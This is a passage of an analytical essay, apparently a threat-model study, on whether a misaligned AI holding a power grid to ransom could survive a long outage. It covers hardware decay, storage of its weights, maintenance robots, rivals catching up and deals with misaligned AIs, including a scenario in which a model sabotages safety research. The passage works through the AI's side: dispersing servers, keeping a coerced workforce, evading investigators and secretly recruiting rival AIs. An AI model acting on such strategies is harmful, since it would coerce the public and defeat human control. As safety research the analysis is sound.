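Delta had eight system-wide outages during the study, and GPU errors caused none of them. Three came from the network, two from the file system and one from a power fluctuation during a tornado. The other two were for maintenance. Excluding maintenance, Delta had an outage about every 142 days. Staff normally had to restart the system afterward, so an AI without staff might have lost the whole machine in under five months, whereas GPU failures alone would have left it most of its servers by then. The AI could perhaps have fixed some of the network and file-system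 faults through software.

Suppose an AI loses 2% of its servers each month to ordinary failures, and each of its sites has a 3% monthly chance of a power or cooling failure that nobody repairs. On average, it will have 54% of its servers left after a year, compared with 78% if no sites failed. If it has only one site, it also has a 31% chance of having no servers left. Spreading the same servers across ten independent sites makes a total loss very unlikely, but the average stays at 54%.

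Training would be hard to spread across data centres for resilience. Lawrence calls this a "non-starter" with current model designs because the chips have to exchange data too quickly. Answering questions or negotiating would be easier to spread across sites, though the specialised hardware would make this expensive.

AI workloads can damage the equipment that keeps a site running. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, August 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, almost all of whom described physical stress on the facilities. When hundreds of thousands of GPUs start and stop together during training, the power they draw can jump or drop within milliseconds. Drew Baglino, who founded a company that makes equipment to manage these swings, said demand can briefly reach 50% above a site's design capacity.

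Malik reports that some batteries installed to smooth these swings needed replacing within months or even weeks. Cranks broke on small gas engines, and turbines cracked at sites in the UK and, according to one source, at xAI's Colossus in Memphis. Cracked or worn parts can lead to electrical flashes that damage the chips. One person who works on financing data centres said some were running only about 80% of the time, which would mean 73 days offline a year.

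These problems occur even though the sites' owners lose money whenever the computers stop. Without maintenance, an AI would probably lose power equipment well before it lost half its GPUs. It could reduce the strain by not training new models during the crisis, or by running useless calculations to keep power demand steady, as some operators already do. The useless calculations would waste electricity, a serious drawback at a site running on stored diesel.

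An attack can shut down a site for much longer. In March 2026, drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Repairs were expected to take months, even though Amazon had staff, access to spare parts, plenty of money and customers waiting. An AI that people were trying to defeat might have none of these advantages, and they could attack the building again.

### Weights in storage

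If every computer is off, the AI survives as long as somebody could still read one copy of its weights. DeepSeek V3's weights, for example, are 671 billion numbers. At one byte each, they take up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a single drive.

Solid-state drives have the shortest published limits. They store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away, faster in heat. JESD218, a standard from the memory-chip industry body JEDEC, requires consumer drives to keep their data without power for at least one year at 30°C, and data-centre drives for at least three months at 40°C.

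Those are minimum periods for drives that have already reached their rated limit for writing data. A lightly used drive in a cool room can keep its data for years, so the AI would not suddenly lose its weights after three months. The risk is greater for heavily used drives in a hot building, and a long outage might cause the building's cooling to fail.

Hard disks store data magnetically, so they do not leak charge in this way. The industry has no standard retention period for unpowered disks comparable to JEDEC's. After years on a shelf, a disk is more likely to fail mechanically, for example because its motor or bearings no longer turn freely. Magnetic tape lasts longest. Manufacturers rate LTO tape, the usual format for data-centre archives, for up to about 30 years in cool, dry storage, though reading it requires a compatible tape drive.

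Extra copies make a complete loss much less likely. If each copy has a 10% chance of becoming unreadable during a year, and the risks are independent, the chance of losing all five copies is 0.001%. The risks would not be independent if the copies were on five drives of the same model in one overheated room, and people who found one copy might work out where the others were.

### Restarting from cold

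Running the AI requires a readable copy of its weights, and somebody must also supply electricity, cooling, enough working chips, a network to connect them and software that can run the model. If the weights are encrypted, that person also needs the key. An AI that kept the only key in a server's working memory would lose it when the power failed.

If the machines still work, loading the model is the quick part of recovery. Li and colleagues timed a restart at 83 seconds, using 80 chips and preparation work saved from an earlier run. Without that saved work, preparing the model's computations could take up to 15 minutes. Neither figure includes the time needed to bring a building back into service after it loses power.

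Equipment that worked before the shutdown may not work afterwards. Cui and colleagues describe a fault in which a server can no longer reach one of its GPUs, often because heating and cooling have loosened a connection. Damp air can corrode components in an unheated building, and the batteries that start the generators can go flat. An engineer could fix most of these problems, but an AI that is switched off could not detect or fix them.

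The weights could therefore outlast the fuel and the servers by decades, and dormancy might suit an AI with very distant goals. A tape could still be readable after 30 years, but somebody would have to find it, have the right equipment and want to restart the AI.

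## Could an AI replace the people who maintain its hardware?

To outlast its current machines, an AI would need failed parts replaced, spares stocked, new chips made, and power plants run, along with the mining and transport that supply them. People do most of this work today. A self-sufficient AI could do all of it with machines it controlled, so it would lose far less in a long outage. No such AI exists, but an AI that only had to get through a few months would need to do much less.

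An AI could lose power within hours if power plant operators walked out, while its failed servers would pile up over months. GPUs last about five to seven years, according to the research group AI Impacts. If the AI's GPUs were evenly spread in age up to that limit, 7% to 10% of them would wear out during a six-month outage. The AI could manage for that long without a chip factory, but probably not without the people who run its power supply.

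### Could an AI survive killing everyone?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, described a scenario in which a powerful AI kills everybody on Earth in the same second. AI Impacts responded that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed the people who maintain its hardware would probably doom itself too. Data centres depend on an electrical grid, and people run its power plants and make the replacement parts. New GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step. Much of the knowledge involved is unwritten. Engineers pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

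According to the post, an AI might be clever enough to work out all these jobs on its own, but it couldn't be confident of that without practice, and would be risking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours would help but wouldn't be enough, since most people have such hands and still take a long time to learn a trade.

People would also find it much easier to notice an AI practising making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. The AI might instead force or persuade skilled workers to help, but it would need all the relevant people, who are spread around the world. And if it didn't care about its own survival, it would probably lack long-term goals, which are the usual explanation for why an AI would seize power. Still, according to the post, murder-suicide happens among people, and an AI could do something similar.

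One commenter agreed that an AI would need a world hospitable to people for at least some time, but thought the post did little to show how long. The commenter complained that its author had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's point of view, and so had overlooked "obvious partial mitigations".

Replying to *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* on the LessWrong forum, one commenter suggested ways a transformative AI (TAI) could keep its hardware running. It might find a much simpler way to make the hardware, use a fraction of today's population to do the necessary jobs, or already have enough automated industry to give it years to learn how to repair the rest. The commenter expected the quickest and cheapest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people around, possibly for generations. Another commenter argued that an AI able to kill everyone at once would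 presumably have secured its independence first.

The objection about partial solutions is stronger for an outage than for human extinction. An AI that killed everyone would eventually have to replace the whole supply chain, whereas one that expected people to give in within six months would only have to slow its hardware losses. It might last that long without becoming self-sufficient if it stripped broken servers for parts, ran fewer machines, or bought extra spares the year before.

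But an AI could plan badly. One reply describes a fairly weak system that takes over computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the people who could do it, but nobody is there to answer and the phones don't work.

### When the workers are alive but not at work

Engineers and their knowledge survive an outage crisis. If the engineers return to work afterwards, the AI loses some months of supplies rather than its whole future, so the AI Impacts argument is weaker in this case. The argument still partly applies, because technicians who stay at home can't maintain the AI's hardware.

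During a long outage, a hardware technician might have no fuel for her car or no phone signal, or be looking after children because the schools have closed. If the outage has stopped bank payments, her employer can't easily pay her. She might also refuse to repair computers for an AI that was holding her town's electricity to ransom, and her government could order her not to.

The AI could restore electricity to the homes of people who maintained its hardware, which might be worth more to them than wages in a cold winter. But if it did, the pattern of lit streets could lead investigators to the sites it most wanted to protect.

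Small disruptions also add up along a supply chain. Suppose a new server needs parts from 20 factories, and the outage leaves each factory with a 95% chance of running in any given month. If the stoppages are independent, all 20 will be running in only 36% of months. Stocks of parts would cover some of the gaps. Factories outside the affected region might keep running, but they would help only if their owners and governments were still willing to supply the AI.

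### What machines can already do in a data centre

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the diagnosis in some data centres, while people still made nearly all the repairs. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google has run for six months across more than 50 computing clusters. When a machine fails its tests, the system identifies which of over 100 replaceable parts is probably at fault and gives a technician the next step to try, such as removing and reinserting a component. The machine then repeats the tests, and expert technicians take over if it still fails after a set number of attempts.

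Google compared the system with its earlier, hand-written rules. Average repair time fell by 18.3% on machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs and by 16.1% on machines with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The H100 figure is rather uncertain because it comes from only 225 repairs. The share of cases that software could diagnose rose from 83.1% to 93.9% on the H100 machines and from 72.9% to 82.8% on the TPUs. An AI that took over such a system could diagnose most faults in its own hardware, but it would still need people or robots to repair them.

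Meta is trying to automate some of its hardware maintenance. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), drawing on WIRED interviews with current and former Meta workers, reports that the company has tested two-armed robots on network cables in Iowa since June 2025. Other robots restart servers or reseat components. One worker said a successful cable-swapping system could eventually remove up to 80% of the work in some roles.

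The cabling robots are still slower than people and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their cameras can't tell a green indicator light from a red one. Workers have to move some of these robots between buildings. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, which are among the machines a powerful AI would have most reason to keep running. Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that the field had produced many pilots and demonstrations but "no provable working solution".

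Even if these robots worked well, they would fix the easiest faults first. A robot that swaps cables would do little about failed GPU boards, the main cause of crashes in IBM's cluster.

Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, turned the levels of automation used for self-driving cars into a scale for measuring progress towards self-maintaining data centres. At Level 0, technicians do everything by hand. At Level 2, robots do specialised jobs under supervision or remote control, and at Level 4 they do every repair without supervision. The Microsoft team was then concentrating on Levels 1 and 2 and thought that a fully self-maintaining data centre was "many years away", though it expected progress to get easier after Level 2.

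One Microsoft prototype unplugs and reinserts the small devices that connect optical cables to network equipment. Another cleans the cable ends and can inspect eight fibres in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person. If it can't get them clean, it signals for human help. Microsoft still describes self-maintaining data centres as a goal.

Angelo (2026) reports in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* that some large data centres also use robots as guards. These robots might help an AI keep intruders out, but they can't replace a circuit board.

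Even designs that assume nobody will be on site still need people elsewhere. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) examines computing clusters in space, where robots would do the routine servicing. It estimates that each megawatt of capacity would require about 70 replacements of failed or worn-out parts a year, or about 190 a day at one gigawatt. At that scale, the design also requires cargo vehicles, warehouses, repair facilities and technical staff.

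An outage would probably produce more of the problems that machines handle worst. In IT Brew's *How automation is changing the human element in data centers*, Michael Gale, an executive at the data company EDB, says that AI is taking over repetitive jobs such as rebooting systems, while people handle unusual events, including crises. About 11% of advertised jobs for data-centre technicians and engineers were remote in 2025, up from 6% the year before. A network failure would cut off remote staff when the AI needed them.

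### How soon could AI become self-sufficient?

In a January 2026 essay, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed self-sufficiency as a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence". A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings. To grow much, it would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Self-sufficiency therefore depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is, so an AI that knew how to run a power station would not qualify if people still did all the physical work there.

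Cotra thinks AI might stop needing humans within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen. In their 2026 conversation, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they traced much of their disagreement to robots.

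Part of the disagreement is about whether robots are limited by their hardware or their software. Lee thinks robots are much worse than people at handling objects. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. Cotra replied that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these are of little use mainly because their software isn't good enough. If she is right, a more capable AI could make existing robots much more useful.

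The evidence from data centres is mixed. Meta's experience gives Lee some support, because a camera that can't see colour is a hardware problem. But Hong and colleagues found that human hands are badly suited to crowded server racks and that a specialised gripper can do better. They saw no need for humanoid robots there. An AI might therefore be able to repair its servers some time before any robot could match a person at mining or construction.

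Lee is at least as worried about repairs to the robots themselves. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery, and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. His example was Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. Six years earlier he had seen them working well and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't that common, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins are part of the reason.

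Any forecast based on production depends heavily on how long the robots last. If manufacturers built 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years. If each robot wore out within a year, only about 5 million of them would still work. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would alone take 10 to 20 years. He conceded that an AI that needed only a thousand robot bodies could tolerate weekly breakdowns and keep replacing the robots.

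They also disagreed about know-how that nobody has written down. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and then improve through trial and error.

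Google's repair system is a small test of whether such knowledge carries over. The system learned from technicians' past repairs on H100 machines, and Google then adapted it to the newer H200. When the H200 became generally available, the system diagnosed 72% of cases correctly, compared with 52% for an earlier version that had not learned from the H100 repairs. Four months later the figures were 94% and 75%. This supports Cotra, since the AI applied years of human experience to a new machine. But people had to do the repairs first, and experts take many months to label the faults on each new type of machine.

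Wen and colleagues also describe a version that avoids repairs technicians have rarely or never tried, because an unsuitable repair could damage the hardware. An AI learning repairs by trial and error during an outage would risk breaking parts it couldn't replace.

The hardest disagreement to settle between Cotra and Lee is how quickly a very capable AI could invent an alternative to humanoid robots. Cotra thinks it might direct people and machines in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological devices that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such a technology could take decades. Experience with delivery robots gives little evidence about who is right, because nobody has yet seen what an AI far better than the best scientists would do with a laboratory.

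Over the next few years, Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how good they are. Lee stresses the robots' cost and how easy they are to repair. He expects specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs and people to do the rest. If robotics improved quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would count any automation that replaced workers in the AI supply chain, whether or not it used humanoids.

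### People who follow an AI's instructions

An AI could become much less dependent on human skill long before it could do without human physical labor. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population maintained by a thousand unskilled workers, with cameras to show the AI what they saw and earpieces to relay its instructions. Lee agreed that something like this might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hoped people wouldn't tolerate it.

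He thought it would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions, because the work is spread all over the world. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the robots can't. The same goes for climbing telephone poles and crawling under floors to connect cables. Cotra thought that millions of robots might do most of the work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. She guessed that AI today depends on tens of millions of people. Neither had counted, and Cotra said she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time.

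Google's technicians already carry out repairs that an AI has chosen, but the technicians are skilled, and experts still handle the hardest cases. *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (Sheera, 2026) quotes a complaint that Meta no longer wants people who can think for themselves.

Data centres have few workers on site. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* cites an analysis that found 15 to 300 workers at a typical AI data centre. Meta's very large Hyperion site in Louisiana is expected to have about 1,000 permanent jobs. An AI with ten ordinary sites might therefore need no more than 3,000 people inside them, plus the crews who supply electricity, fuel and parts. A workforce of that size isn't enough to sustain an AI for decades, but it might be enough for six months if the AI had plenty of spare parts.

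The size of the workforce matters because an outage harms the AI's workers along with everybody else. If 30% of them stopped coming to work, an AI that depends on 1,000 people would need 300 replacements, and it could recruit almost anyone if the job consisted of following instructions. It could also keep a workforce that small warm, fed and paid. With a workforce of 20 million, it would have to replace 6 million people. It couldn't easily protect the rest, because they live in the same cities as the people it is trying to pressure, so doing more harm to the public would also do more damage to its own supply chain.

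Cotra argues that once an AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, a small group that it has coerced, or that has willingly changed sides, could be enough. She thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical work. If so, dependence on human labour would not guarantee safety, although the AIs would have good reason to keep their workers healthy and the power running.

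A small workforce would have weaknesses too. Police might be able to find a thousand people who kept driving to the same ten buildings, and a single worker who changed her mind could pull out cables even if the AI could see her doing it through her camera. The earpieces also need a working network. An AI could try to avoid these problems by limiting the outage to places where none of its workers or suppliers lived, but it would have less leverage if the people it wanted concessions from lived outside those places.

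## What do rival AIs and developers gain while it waits?

An AI could keep every server running through a long outage and still lose bargaining power, because developers elsewhere would go on building better systems. Much of its leverage comes from doing things that people and their own AI tools can't undo. If it has locked engineers out of a grid's control systems, they need to bargain only until they have a tool that can break the lock. Hardware that the AI wins in the ninth month of the outage will also be less useful to it if a stronger AI is by then competing for the same resources.

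How long rivals take to catch up depends on the size of the AI's lead and on how fast each side improves. Suppose the AI starts six months ahead of the best system that people can use. If the outage stops it from improving and rivals keep improving at the normal speed, they catch up in six months. If it can still improve at half that speed, they take a year.

### How fast others catch up

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The top ten were all within about 0.2 points of each other, or a little over four months of progress, so a six-month lead would be large.

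They also estimated how quickly better methods reduce the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing, they compared three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within each family were trained with the same recipe but different amounts of computing. The computing needed fell by a factor of about six a year, or 2.4 in six months. At that rate, a rival that needed 100 days on its cluster to match the AI when the outage began would need about 41 days half a year later. The estimate is very uncertain because results from the three families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold reduction each year.

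MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. One commenter on the post objected that a few models, such as Grok 3, account for the result, because their developers made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of computing. But the commenter agreed that later models do match such a system with far less computing. If a misaligned AI's developer had also made up for inefficient methods this way, rivals might catch up very quickly during an outage, when the AI may have stopped improving.

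These estimates rely on models released up to 2025, and progress had already sped up by then. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best scores on its own index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

Progress in 2026 was faster still on some tests. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games. When it launched in March, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A jump on one new test probably exaggerates general progress, but engineers trying to recover a grid that a hostile AI had reconfigured would want a tool that could work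 out how an unfamiliar system behaves.

The same months give a more direct example of a model losing its lead. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then overtook it on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. By mid-November, OpenAI's cheaper everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol, had matched GPT-6 Astra at $1.01 a task, compared with Astra's $6.24. An AI at GPT-6 Astra's level that stopped improving during an outage starting in September would have lost its lead in about eleven weeks.

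According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. Anthropic could keep doing research during those four months, but an AI short of electricity might not be able to.

People who lost access to one model might soon get another. OpenAI decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't stay within its instructions well enough. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a replacement came out nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the replacement beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

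A crisis might also slow rivals down. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. People would have much stronger reasons to stop training if an AI were holding a country's electricity to ransom.

Developers are already discussing how they might slow down together. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Each company would commit not to train models past a common limit until it could understand and monitor them well enough. The limit would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a newly trained model predicts text.

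If every developer stopped at such a limit during an outage crisis, the AI's lead would last longer. But governments would probably exempt work on defeating the AI. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Tech Trenches notes that alignment, security and safety work is exempt even from that short delay.

### How long models stay in use

Developers' retirement schedules are another rough guide to how long an AI stays useful to people. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google Cloud's *Model versions* and OpenAI's equivalent page.

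| Model | Date of the model | Retirement date | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | April 2027 | 17 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | October 2026 at the earliest | At least 16 months |

A six-month outage would take up between a third and a half of these lifespans. An AI that had escaped its developer wouldn't have to follow the retirement schedule, but it would still be affected, because the developer's computers go to newer models. Anthropic says it retires old models because it needs the capacity.

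Developers release new models long before they retire old ones. Anthropic's earliest possible retirement dates appear to fall a year after release. If so, it released five Opus models between February and September 2026, about one every two months. At that rate, an AI that waited out a six-month outage would face people with tools three versions newer than the ones they had when it began.

### What an early misaligned AI can expect from its successors

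Being overtaken is a serious loss only if the newer AI has different goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* examines this problem for an AI with secret goals of its own and less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

The essay imagines CoCo-Q, a misaligned model that automates software engineering at an AI company in March 2028. CoCo-Q wants to take power but can see that it would fail. It mostly does as its developers ask, sabotages some safety research and finds a few security holes that it never uses. In December the company deploys CoCo-R, which can automate all of AI research, and this eventually leads to an AI takeover. The story doesn't suggest that CoCo-Q gets what it wanted.

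For CoCo-Q to keep much influence, a later AI would have to gain power and be willing to advance CoCo-Q's goals. The essay considers three reasons the later AI might be willing. It might happen to have similar goals, which the essay calls convergence. It might reward CoCo-Q for having helped it, which would be a kind of trade. Or CoCo-Q might have secretly influenced its training to give it the goals CoCo-Q wanted, a form of alignment.

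Redwood Research is doubtful about all three. Convergence is almost impossible if each AI mainly wants things for itself, and unlikely if many different goals would have produced equally good behaviour in training. Developers could make it even less likely by changing the training data between models. Trade is difficult because the later AI doesn't exist yet and can't agree to anything. Alignment would require CoCo-Q to secretly succeed at a task its own developers had failed at, and it might not have had time to work out what it valued.

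An AI in an outage crisis has more leverage than CoCo-Q but would face the same problem with any system that overtook it. Suppose that each month there is a 10% chance that a rival overtakes it for good, and that a world run by the rival would give it only 20% of what it wants. If it is otherwise sure to win, waiting six months reduces what it can expect to get by 37%, even if nobody attacks it and none of its hardware fails. If its weights are preserved, people might run it again later, but by then newer systems could control most of the resources.

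### When rival AIs would side with people

Many rival AIs would help people without asking for anything, because they do what their developers want. Others might be misaligned too and would help only if they expected to gain from it.

Redwood Research proposes that developers pay misaligned AIs by donating money to foundations set up to advance the AIs' interests. In exchange, an AI might admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging research, or reveal security holes and the signals that copies use to coordinate. During an outage, a rival AI could offer something more urgent, such as the location of hidden copies or a way to regain control of a power station.

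The essay compares an early AI's choice to that of someone in a besieged city who considers opening the gates in the hope of a reward. The AI can side with people or with a later, more powerful AI. People have a great advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly, while the later AI can't promise anything yet. People may also need to reward only one or a few AIs, whereas a besieged city might have to reward thousands of people to keep them loyal.

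Much of this advantage would disappear in an outage crisis. The AI that caused the outage already exists and could make its own offers, at least to rivals it could reach without their developers noticing. People would then have to compete with it on how much they offered and how likely they were to keep their promises.

The AI might struggle to make its offer believable. Suppose a rival could give either the AI or people an 80% chance of winning. The AI promises the rival something worth 50, but the rival sees a 10% chance that the AI would share anything once it no longer needed help. That offer is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × 50, or 4. People promise something worth 10, and the rival sees a 60% chance that they would keep their promise. Their offer is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10, or 4.8, so the rival should help people.

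A rival would have more reason to end the crisis if its own computers were losing power. A rival outside the blackout might prefer to stay out of the dispute, since a long outage would weaken both the waiting AI and the people who could otherwise restrain the rival. A misaligned rival could help people just enough to keep the crisis going.

### Why a deal might fail

People and a rival AI may fail to reach a deal because there is too little to gain, because the AI doesn't trust people to pay, or because people don't trust the AI to do its part. These problems compound each other. If a rival expects to gain 25 units of value by staying neutral and thinks there is only a 20% chance of payment, people have to offer it more than 125 units. Redwood Research warns that a very large offer may be less believable.

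Whoever is talking to the AI may not be able to give it what it wants. An AI company can donate money or provide computing time, but it can't promise on behalf of a government that nobody will ever retrain a misaligned AI, and officials in the middle of a national emergency might forbid it to negotiate at all. The period in which a deal is useful may also be short, because a weak AI has little to offer and a very strong one might prefer to try to seize control. If AI progress is fast, a weak AI could become that strong within months.

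AIs also have good reason to doubt human promises. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* quotes Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, as saying that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing their misalignment. Researchers routinely test models in invented scenarios, so an AI that received an urgent message about a blackout might conclude that it was in another test. Even an AI that believed the message could doubt that it would keep the money, because it has no legal right to own property and somebody could take the money back. An outage would also make payment harder, because a bank transfer is worth little while the banks are offline.

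The AI might also stop cooperating after people had paid. People can check that a power station is running again, but it is much harder to confirm that the AI hasn't left itself a way back in. They would do best to buy help they could verify at once. For help they couldn't, Redwood Research suggests holding most of the payment until better tools can show whether the AI kept its word. That would suit a patient AI, but one that discounted the future steeply might refuse.

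At least one small experiment has used a real payment. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object openly to tasks it didn't want to do, instead of misleading them. In some versions, they also promised to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the money. But the payment made no more difference than an offer to pass its objections on to Fish. This suggests that an AI may respond to an offer, but it is little evidence of whether a more capable AI with long-term goals would turn against another AI for money.

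A payment could also encourage the behaviour it was meant to stop. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more to have evidence to sell. Similarly, an AI that expected a large reward for ending outages might help start one.

### Local and global outages

A local outage weakens an AI's position most if its computers are inside the affected area. Its research then slows or stops, while developers elsewhere still have electricity, staff and new chips. If its computers are outside the area, it can keep improving too, as long as people don't cut it off.

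Losing some of its computers may set a misaligned AI back less than one would expect. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate that the leading US developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. By the same reasoning, losing half its computers for a long period would set an AI back about three months, and losing 90% would set it back about 11. These are extrapolations from developers' progress in normal times, but they suggest that an AI with a large lead could lose a lot of hardware and stay ahead.

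Rivals might also have been learning from the AI. Chinese models trail US ones by about seven months, and ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers didn't benefit from following US ones. They train on the outputs of US models, buy training data after the price has fallen and pick up techniques that others have already tested. If the AI was the world's most advanced model and stopped answering outside requests, its rivals would lose a model to learn from. But they could still use outputs they had saved, and the AI's developer might have the weights or an earlier version to study.

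A global outage would slow rivals too. It could idle their data centres, interrupt chip production and keep researchers at home. How much this would protect the AI's lead depends on how much progress developers can make without more hardware.

Ho and colleagues estimated that if the computing used for training stayed constant, better methods alone would raise capabilities by about 0.3 points a year, a little over half the normal pace. The plausible range is 0.1 to 0.5 points. Developers have sometimes achieved a lot with limited hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which its Chinese developer trained in about 2.8 million GPU-hours despite export controls on advanced chips.

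A long halt in chip supplies would probably slow the search for better methods too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes a person. In their model, algorithmic progress depends partly on investment in computing, so a slowdown in computing slows algorithmic progress as well. Epoch AI adds that some new methods help only at large scale, so a developer without spare computers couldn't benefit from them.

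The next table shows how long a six-month lead would last in each of four outages. The speeds are illustrative except for 55%, which follows from Ho and colleagues' estimate for constant computing.

| Outage | AI's speed of progress | Rivals' speed of progress | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, with the AI inside it | 0% | 100% | 6 months |
| Global, but rivals keep their existing computers running | 0% | 55% | 11 months |
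| Global, with most data centres off | 0% | 10% | 5 years |
| Global, with most data centres off but the AI still able to do some research | 10% | 10% | The lead does not shrink |

An AI that cared only about staying ahead would therefore prefer a global outage. But that would threaten its own supply of chips, fuel and spare parts, and would give every government and rival AI a reason to work against the AI. Some of them might be content to wait out a local outage.

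### An AI with little to fear from rivals

An AI could start so far ahead that losing a few months would hardly matter. If rivals improved at the normal pace, an AI with a five-year lead could stop improving for a year and still be four years ahead. People would have no comparable system to turn to.

The evidence on current models does not suggest a lead of that size. Ho and colleagues found that the leading developers are probably a few months apart. The gap may be larger than public releases suggest, because companies sometimes use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the US lead over China for this reason. To lead by several years, an AI would probably need to have sped up its own development, and Kaplan says developers must not allow that without human oversight. An AI that far ahead might also have better ways to get what it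 wanted than bargaining over a power grid.

The AI might also be content for a successor to win. If it expected a rival to achieve 95% of the AI's goals instead of 20%, the six-month loss in the earlier example would fall from 37% to about 2%. This is most plausible if the successor is a newer model from the same developer, trained on much of the same data. It's less plausible if the AI wants something for itself, such as to keep running.

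An AI would lose little by waiting if its successors were likely to achieve most of what it wanted, but it would also have less reason to hold out. It could restore the power, accept whatever people did to it, and leave the rest to a successor.

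## When would holding out really be cheap?

The premise that an AI loses nothing by waiting fails as a general rule, because an AI can lose a great deal without feeling anything. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that some AIs, in some situations, would lose so little that people could treat the loss as zero. Other AIs would lose a lot and still outlast people.

### Adding up the losses

An AI that waits can lose value to discounting, to the risk of shutdown or retraining, and to rivals. If these losses are independent, the share of its expected payoff that it keeps after t months is

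[(1 − a) × (1 − h) × (1 − r)]^t,

where a is the monthly loss to discounting, h is the hazard rate and r is the monthly loss to rivals. Nobody has measured these rates for any AI, so all the rates below are illustrative.

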